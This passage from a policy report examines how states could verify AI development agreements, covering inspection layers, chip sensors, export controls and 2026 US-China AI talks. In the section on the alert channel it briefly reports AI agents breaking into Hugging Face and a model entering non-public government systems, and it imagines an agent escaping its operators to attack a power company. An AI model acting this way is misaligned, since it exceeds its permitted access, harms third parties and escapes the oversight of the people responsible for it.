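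Inspections don't have to be perfect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether the two states were complying, they could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

How much monitoring reveals depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning that material into weapons might require them to search many military bases. An AI data centre is large, like the plants, but it may also hold a company's most valuable secrets and do work for the armed forces.

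States don't need inspections to verify a limit they can check from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count. Britain resisted the inspections needed for wider limits because they might have exposed its military weaknesses.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but because of this obstruction the inspections never reassured Washington. That failure contributed to the 2003 invasion. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement could likewise mistake a government's secrecy for proof of cheating.

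### Six layers of verification

Most proposals for AI try to check compliance while revealing as little else as possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Governments or companies would declare their chips and how they use them. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no undeclared projects are running in known or hidden data centres.

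The paper describes six ways to verify compliance, which it calls layers. A complete version of any one layer could in principle be enough on its own.

| Layer | What it checks, and how | Readiness in July 2025 | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the models, data and code they run | Basic versions exist, but probably could not withstand a determined state | All code and data, if the protections fail |
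| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The sampled data, unless the analysis is secure |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors measure power use, for example, to estimate how much computing took place; inspectors repeat samples of declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Little from the sensors; repeating work requires code and models |
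| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain | Whatever employees disclose |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain | Secrets that employees reveal by accident |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use; effectiveness uncertain | Potentially anything, because the target cannot set limits |

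Confidential computing is one way to protect secrets in the chip-based layer. The chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, and releases only the result, such as whether a model passed a safety test. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

A rival government would be much harder to keep out than an ordinary hacker. In 2024, people found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such security features. Fixing design flaws might require replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

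The other technical layers use separate equipment so that they don't rely on the chips' own security. Much of the analysis would take place in a small computing centre that both sides trust, which they would first have to build. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the side under inspection would guard the building and control what information left it. Neither side would have to trust the other completely.

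Whistleblowing and interviews need much less preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a large project would be hard to keep secret if even a few employees objected. A smaller, carefully chosen team would be less likely to talk, and companies may need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

Combining verification layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. If the same weakness defeated all three, the chance would still be 50%. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, but that seems optimistic for whistleblowers, interviews and informants, which all depend on someone inside the project talking.

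### How soon states could use them

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to hide a violation. They accept that most of the verification technology needs years of work, but argue that governments could verify many agreements soon if they gave inspectors enough access. The report, written for MIRI, is dated November 2024 and appeared on a preprint server in June 2025.

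| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to check | Those using thousands of chips for months | Possibly small data centres too |
| Visits to data centres | A supplement to the six layers | A substitute for missing technology, possible within a year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective |
| New verification hardware | No overall date; major research problems come first | One to two years to develop equipment that sits beside chips, and another to make and install it; perhaps three to five years for features inside chips |

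The two reports mostly agree about the weaknesses of current hardware but disagree more about how far physical access can make up for them. Scher and Thiergart assume governments that badly want a deal, which makes frequent visits and cameras plausible. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would satisfy governments with more secrets to protect.

Scher and Thiergart propose one way to verify compliance without access to code. Data centres would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow connections to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for answering users' written questions, but not for training one large model across many groups by the usual methods. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras, and would learn little about the models.

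The limits would hinder some legitimate work, such as generating video, and new training methods might make them less effective. Still, this looks like one of the best options for an agreement that had to start soon, because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and reveals little.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the present in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even when assuming that small, scattered data centres can train large models and that algorithms improve quickly. The three reports are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each contributed to two of them.

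### What is easy to see, and what is hard

Chip production is the easiest part of AI to monitor, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Chips that are already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for, according to the paper's estimate. Governments that may want an agreement later have a good reason to start counting chips now.

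Large data centres are also fairly easy to see, mainly because of their cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant that satellites can usually spot; about 10 megawatts of power use |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | Almost nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

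An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers. But a government could deliberately make even a large site harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites could not come close to enforcing the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

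A rival that finds a data centre would still need cooperation or good intelligence to know whether its chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

Research on algorithms is even harder to monitor, because a new training method takes up almost no space and can begin with a few people and small experiments. Governments could track the hundreds or thousands of experts able to do frontier work, which Scher and Thiergart think is feasible within a year. This would reveal whether leading researchers had disappeared into a secret project, but not what they were thinking about at their normal jobs.

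### Prototypes in 2026

The clearest test so far supports one idea in the MIRI report, in which inspectors would record a chip's electrical behaviour during permitted work and later look for differences. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one Nvidia H200, using a clamp-on sensor outside the chip. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

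One detector caught all 188 scored episodes of forbidden training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of forbidden training did worse against some disguises that were not in those examples, and in one test the detection rate fell to 43%.

This is an impressive result for a cheap external sensor, but it comes from one chip running a small model. The method also depends on reliable recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recordings are unreliable, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

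False alarms could also be a problem. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so it isn't reliable, and inspectors could ignore alarms that affected only a few chips, since a large training run uses thousands. This still needs to be tested in a full data centre.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The tap makes a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor can later ask for the original data, and the fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered it. A secure facility would check the data without revealing it to the auditor.

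Neither the United States nor China would have to trust a processor that the other had made. The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

Larger trials have begun. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system to repeat samples of declared work on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its results are more useful than assurances from the two firms, which both have an interest in showing that verification can work.

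These projects are much closer to laboratory trials than to a system two rival governments could use. The American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the US government and industry build shared test sites and then one fully verifiable data centre. The centre would show whether the separate methods work together without slowing the computers or leaking secrets.

### Showing restraint without full inspection

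A government can also try to reassure a rival through its own actions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They focus on how a country uses AI, but similar methods could help support a halt in development.

A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by imitating. One type, called tying hands, makes breaking a promise later more damaging to the state that made it. For example, a president who makes a public commitment could lose credibility by abandoning it. A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the threatening action very difficult or impossible.

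Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might not believe these signals. First, AI could make a country so powerful that the losses that used to deter it from cheating no longer mattered. In the example above, undetected cheating gains a state 1. If the cheating is discovered only after the state has gained from it, the loss from breaking the promise must exceed 1 to deter it. If the first prize rises from 10 to 100, that loss must exceed 23.5, and damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be that large a loss. Second, intentions change, especially when a new leader takes office.

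Signals can still help when a rival is unsure about the danger. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI could give one country lasting dominance, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use its power against China. Together, these give a 12.5% chance of the outcome China fears. A signal that halved the last estimate would cut this to about 6%, which might be enough to prevent an attack on American data centres. Persuading China to halt its own programme would probably take much more reassurance.

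Many signals also need some verification. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, but a foreign government can't easily tell which instructions a secret military model follows.

A more convincing signal would be one that satellites can see. The United States could stop building very large data centres for six months and invite China to do the same. This would be expensive, and each side could check most of it without sending inspectors. The pause would not show what existing chips were doing, so it would slow the race rather than stop it. It would still be a useful first step for two governments that were not ready to open their data centres.

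### Verification or political will

Such an offer would also help show what is preventing an agreement. If the United States and China accepted limits they could check by satellite but rejected limits that required inspections, verification would be the likely obstacle. By early December 2026, they had not agreed to limit even the size of their data centres, which suggests a lack of political will is the more immediate problem.

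Negotiating records could provide better evidence of whether verification is the obstacle. Verification would be the obstacle if both governments privately accepted the same limit and then disagreed only about access. But a government can use inspections as an excuse, so the other side should offer a less intrusive method that meets the stated objection. If the government raises a new objection each time, it probably doesn't want the limit.

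Changes in technology offer another test. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1987 treaty on land-based missiles became possible after the superpowers came to see inspections as less of a threat to their security. If the tests at Lucid Computing went well and serious negotiations followed, that would suggest problems with verification had been holding governments back. If several methods withstood years of attack and neither government showed any interest, the explanation would have to be political.

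Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of verification hardware, and an expected $2–10 million for related work in 2025. Both came from private funders. A government that wanted an agreement and thought verification was the main difficulty would have good reason to spend far more. Amodo describes a July 2026 request for US government support from leading figures at the major AI developers. That request gives Washington an easy opportunity to spend more.

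The two obstacles also affect each other. Harack and colleagues argue that reliable verification gives leaders more political room to make a deal, so some of the apparent lack of will may come from doubts about checking. Political change can also affect whether verification is sufficient. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. Sensors that were useless to one pair of leaders might therefore be enough for their successors.

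## Chip controls, Chinese countermeasures and the 2026 talks

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, and China has responded by restricting minerals that American factories need. In 2026 the two governments began regular talks about the dangers of AI. The chip controls are the main case of economic pressure on a great power over AI, but they are an imperfect test of whether pressure can bring such a power into an agreement, because Washington never made that the aim.

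### What the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the controls. The main changes were:

| Date | Measure | Stated purpose | China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Keep high-end chips out of Chinese military projects | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered weaker chips, and Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Close loopholes | Tighter |
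| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: limited chip sales to most of the world | Prevent diversion and keep advanced AI among trusted partners | No lasting change; Washington dropped the rule in May 2025 |
| April–July 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then allowed it | Keep it out of supercomputers, then keep Chinese developers on American technology | Tighter, then looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule: extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they at least half own | Stop evasion through affiliates | Tighter for six weeks, then suspended |
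| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Strengthen national security | Looser |
| May 2026 | Told sellers that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences | Clarify the 2023 rule | Tighter in practice |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in other countries' data centres | Stop Chinese companies training advanced models on rented chips | Tighter |

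None of these measures was meant to make China accept limits on its AI. The Diffusion Rule most resembled a club, because many countries could have doubled their chip allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington, but China was not eligible.

The H200 licences came with conditions. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have the chips tested there and check who would use them. Trump also wanted 25% of the revenue. The United States had something to sell that China lacked, and it asked for money and customer checks instead of inspections.

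### Smuggled, bought abroad and rented

The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, 140,000 H100s in one place could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days. On 8 December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. The same day, Trump announced that China could buy H200s legally.

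The largest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own inquiries. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). PBS News reported that Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He said the company had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence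 of wrongdoing by Nvidia, according to Newsweek.

Chinese companies also bought chips openly through subsidiaries outside China. Reuters traced this loophole to the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, BIS said the subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, but its new guidance let the data centres keep using the chips they had. By then, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached the subsidiaries, though this is a rough figure from a single industry source, reported in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

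The November 2026 rule dealt with rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of a chip's power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so this is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

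That many chips would take about 16 days to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run and more than four years to complete one of 10²⁶. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips in a single data centre, or a linked group of them, to train a modest model but not a frontier one. They could rent below the limit at several unconnected sites, but training one model across those sites would be difficult. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

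### What four years of controls did to China's AI

The controls have hurt China's computing supply. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, China has received only about a tenth of new AI computing power, and Huawei makes far too little to fill the gap. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The effect on Chinese models has been smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: four to 14 months). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) likewise describes China as slightly behind.

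The United States received about seven times as much of the new computing power as China. The calculation used earlier for Anthropic's projected lead then gives these lags:

| Yearly fall in computation needed to match a given capability | Expected Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months |
| 16-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

A seven-month lag fits the two faster rates best. This counts against the allied bloc's hope that a large advantage in chips will produce a lead long enough to make China give up. The calculation is crude because both countries use many of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese companies can rent more abroad.

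Copying American models through distillation is another possible reason for the short lag. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. They said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that during talks in July Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

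If distillation explains most of China's progress, American companies could make chip controls more effective by blocking distillation. Blocking it would gain the United States much less if Chinese researchers would have found the same methods anyway.

China's response to the H200 offer suggests that Beijing now wants independence as well as chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own supply, though he judged it "probably many years behind" in doing so (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Yet looser chip controls were one of Xi Jinping's main requests in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Both make sense if China wants the best chips, or the machines to make them, and doesn't want to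 depend on second-tier products that Washington could cut off again. A coalition hoping to exchange chips for restraint would probably have to offer more than the H200.

### China's mineral controls and the truce

In December 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States one day after Washington tightened its controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell.

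China went much further on 9 October 2025, nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule. Its new rules would have required companies anywhere in the world to get Chinese permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would have reviewed case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China was copying the American method of controlling foreign products that depend on a domestic input.

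Both governments eased their restrictions at the end of that month. China agreed to suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals to American users and their suppliers, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that suspension to 10 January 2027.

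The truce did not fully restore the mineral trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. Almost 11 months later, the White House was still working to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

China's retaliation helped stop the newest American rule, but the ban on the most advanced chips stayed. The retaliation also seems to have made Washington more careful. Trump suggested in November 2026 that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Even so, the rule on rented chips came out on 16 November, during the truce, and took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille,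 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed. Domestic pressure can therefore lead a government to risk retaliation it had been trying to avoid.

The October 2025 exchange is a warning for a middle-power coalition. The United States suspended a rule within six weeks, even though it has the world's largest economy and a single government making its decisions. A coalition with a similarly large economy would have to keep several governments united under the same pressure.

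### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides did not arrange a second round, but that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formally establish it. Their summit produced a Board of Trade, to oversee trade in less sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment. The AI dialogue then began inside the trade negotiations. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, at the eighth round of trade consultations since the tariff war. China's commerce ministry called their AI discussion the first under the trade consultations, according to Global Times'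 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

A few days later, Xi visited Washington. Before their meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) noted that day. On 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up an incident channel and hold another round of the dialogue in November. They also extended the trade truce by two months.

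Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and to create a direct line for alerts. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the results differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
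|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | AI dialogue |
| Agenda | Testing before release, human judgement, incident alerts | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Outcome in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" (Trump); humans to take part in major military decisions involving AI (Bessent) | A call from Xi for more communication on safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control |

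The names matter because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, so an agreement about it need not concern the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to ban. The White House said that both leaders had chosen the term, but *Urgent* (2026), a report of the September agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence".

The military pledge could be the most important result, because it would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention it. Xi's general statement about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it doesn't commit China's armed forces to anything specific. The pledge is unwritten and only one government has described it, so it is much weaker than China's 1992 promise on missile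 exports. That promise was in writing, and the two governments still disagreed about what it covered.

Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. He said the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

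It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, and neither account of the Shenzhen summit describes a working session on AI. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised round. If so, the round produced general statements but no published rules for the alert channel.

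### An alert channel without rules

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identified three gaps in the governments' public statements on the channel: what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff it, and what either side should do after an alert. Two 2026 events show why the first gap matters. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI later said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June. Neither attack was on China, so Washington might have had no reason to report them if the channel covers only threats to the other country's security, but it would have had to report both if the channel covers any serious loss of control.

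Washington might also have learned of these events too late to give a useful warning, because companies are usually the first to know what their models have done. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the arrangement. For the arrangement to work, AI developers would need to report incidents to their governments quickly, including embarrassing ones.

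Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees an advantage in starting with alerts, because the two countries only have to recognise that both are vulnerable, not trust each other first. If an American AI agent escaped its operators' control and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an act of war. Sun thinks named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures would help officials work out what had happened.

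Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline is of little use if one government gains by not answering. AI incidents might be different, because a country whose systems were under attack would need information quickly.

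Even a reliable channel for incident alerts would do little to slow the race. In the coordination game at the start of this report, each country needs to know whether the other is holding back. An alert would show that something had gone wrong, but not how many chips the other side was using or what it was training.

### Four explanations for the talks

The governments may have started talking because American chip controls hurt China, because Chinese mineral controls hurt the United States, because AI incidents frightened both, or because AI was convenient to add to a wider trade bargain. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

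| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip pressure | China offers limits on its AI in return for access to chips | A Chinese offer of inspections or training limits, tied to chip licences |
| Chinese counter-pressure | Washington eases controls, or agrees to talk, to keep minerals flowing | A delay to the rule on rented chips after a cut in mineral supplies |
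| Fear after AI incidents | Talks follow incidents and concentrate on preventing accidents | An urgent meeting on AI after an incident, outside the trade schedule |
| Trade bargain | AI meetings follow the trade calendar and produce vague promises | A breakdown in AI talks over tariffs or farm purchases |

Chip pressure is the explanation for China's participation in AI talks with the least support so far. Xi's request for looser controls shows that they hurt China, but China has not publicly offered any limit on its AI in return. The timing also fits poorly, because Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue in May 2026, four months after Washington had loosened the controls by licensing the H200. More plausibly, China attends AI talks partly because they give it another chance to ask for chips, as it did at the Geneva meeting.

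China's mineral controls explain the truce better than they explain the AI dialogue. They gave the Trump administration a strong reason to keep relations calm, and both sides began their suspensions at the same time. But Washington could have protected its mineral supply by discussing only trade. And if mineral pressure were the whole explanation, the United States probably would not have tightened the chip rules three days before a summit.

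The content of the talks is consistent with fear as a motive. Two governments worried about accidents and misunderstandings would want an incident channel, and Bessent proposed one two months after the Hugging Face attack. But that attack can't explain why Trump and Xi had discussed a dialogue in May, and Trump's public opposition to new rules suggests that the fear was limited. He could still support a channel, because he would give up very little and it would not restrict American companies.

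The timing is consistent with a trade bargain. The first dialogue took place during trade consultations, the governments announced the next round alongside a truce extension, and the November discussion coincided with another trade summit. Bessent and He also lead the tariff negotiations. A vague AI pledge also gives both leaders an easy way to show progress while harder subjects remain unsettled.

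Most likely, trade determined when and where the governments met, and concern about incidents determined what they discussed. Minerals help explain why Washington wanted the truce to last. Chip pressure may have mattered less because the United States never offered to relax the controls in return for limits on AI.

If the truce ends in January 2027 and the AI dialogue survives, that would be strong evidence that both governments value the dialogue for its own sake. Its collapse would be harder to interpret, since a new trade war could make leaders too hostile to cooperate even on dangers they both fear. A serious AI incident during a quiet period in the trade talks would be a better test of whether fear of those dangers motivates the dialogue. Fear would look important if officials met within days, but not if they waited for the next trade round.

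The rule on rented chips may provide another test of the counter-pressure explanation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If Washington granted many licences or extended the deadline just after China restricted minerals, that would support the explanation, although lobbying by American chip companies could produce the same result.

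### When AI safety can be traded for something else

Putting AI into the trade talks has practical advantages. Bessent and He meet often and report to their presidents, whereas the Geneva talks had no second round. Trade negotiators can also compensate a country for accepting a limit. Suppose a limit on training is worth 8 to the United States but would leave China worse off by 5. China would refuse the limit if it got nothing in return. If the United States adds chips to the deal that are worth 6 to China, and giving them up leaves the United States worse off by 2, the United States gains 6 overall and China gains 1.

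The same arrangement can lead governments to demand concessions for measures that both would otherwise accept freely. Suppose the alert channel is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China. Both would take part without a concession. But once the channel is part of a larger negotiation, China could threaten to leave it unless Washington made a trade concession worth 3. If Washington believed the threat, it would do better to make the concession than to lose the channel. The United States could make similar threats against China. The government that worries more about AI accidents would be easier to exploit.

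Trade bargaining could also discourage honest reports. A government that admits to losing control of an AI system gives its rival an argument for tighter chip controls or for compensation. It may then delay its report until it knows more, which defeats the purpose of an early warning. Both governments would need to promise not to use an alert in a trade dispute, and that promise would be hard to enforce.

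On the American side, these subjects already overlap heavily. Bessent negotiates tariffs with He and speaks for the AI dialogue. His department, the Treasury, also helped to write the rule on rented chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. These roles give Bessent unusual power to offer chips in return for limits on AI. They also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that an American safety proposal is another way of preserving the American lead, particularly since Bessent describes that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

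Congress may reduce what Bessent can offer. According to Tang, some senators want the power to review licences for advanced chips going to China. Such a law would make it harder to permit chip sales in return for farm purchases, but also in return for inspections.

Moving AI safety out of the trade talks would not fully protect it, because disputes over Taiwan have led China to suspend talks that were not part of a trade negotiation. China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. At Shenzhen, Xi again warned that mishandling Taiwan could disrupt relations.

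Separating the alert channel from negotiations over training limits would still remove one source of danger. Officials could attach the channel to the agreement on military crisis communications the two governments announced in September, and have technical staff stay in contact whatever happens to tariffs. The training limits could remain in the economic talks, since China would probably want chips in return. The next opportunity to separate the channel from those talks is the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to decide the future of the truce.
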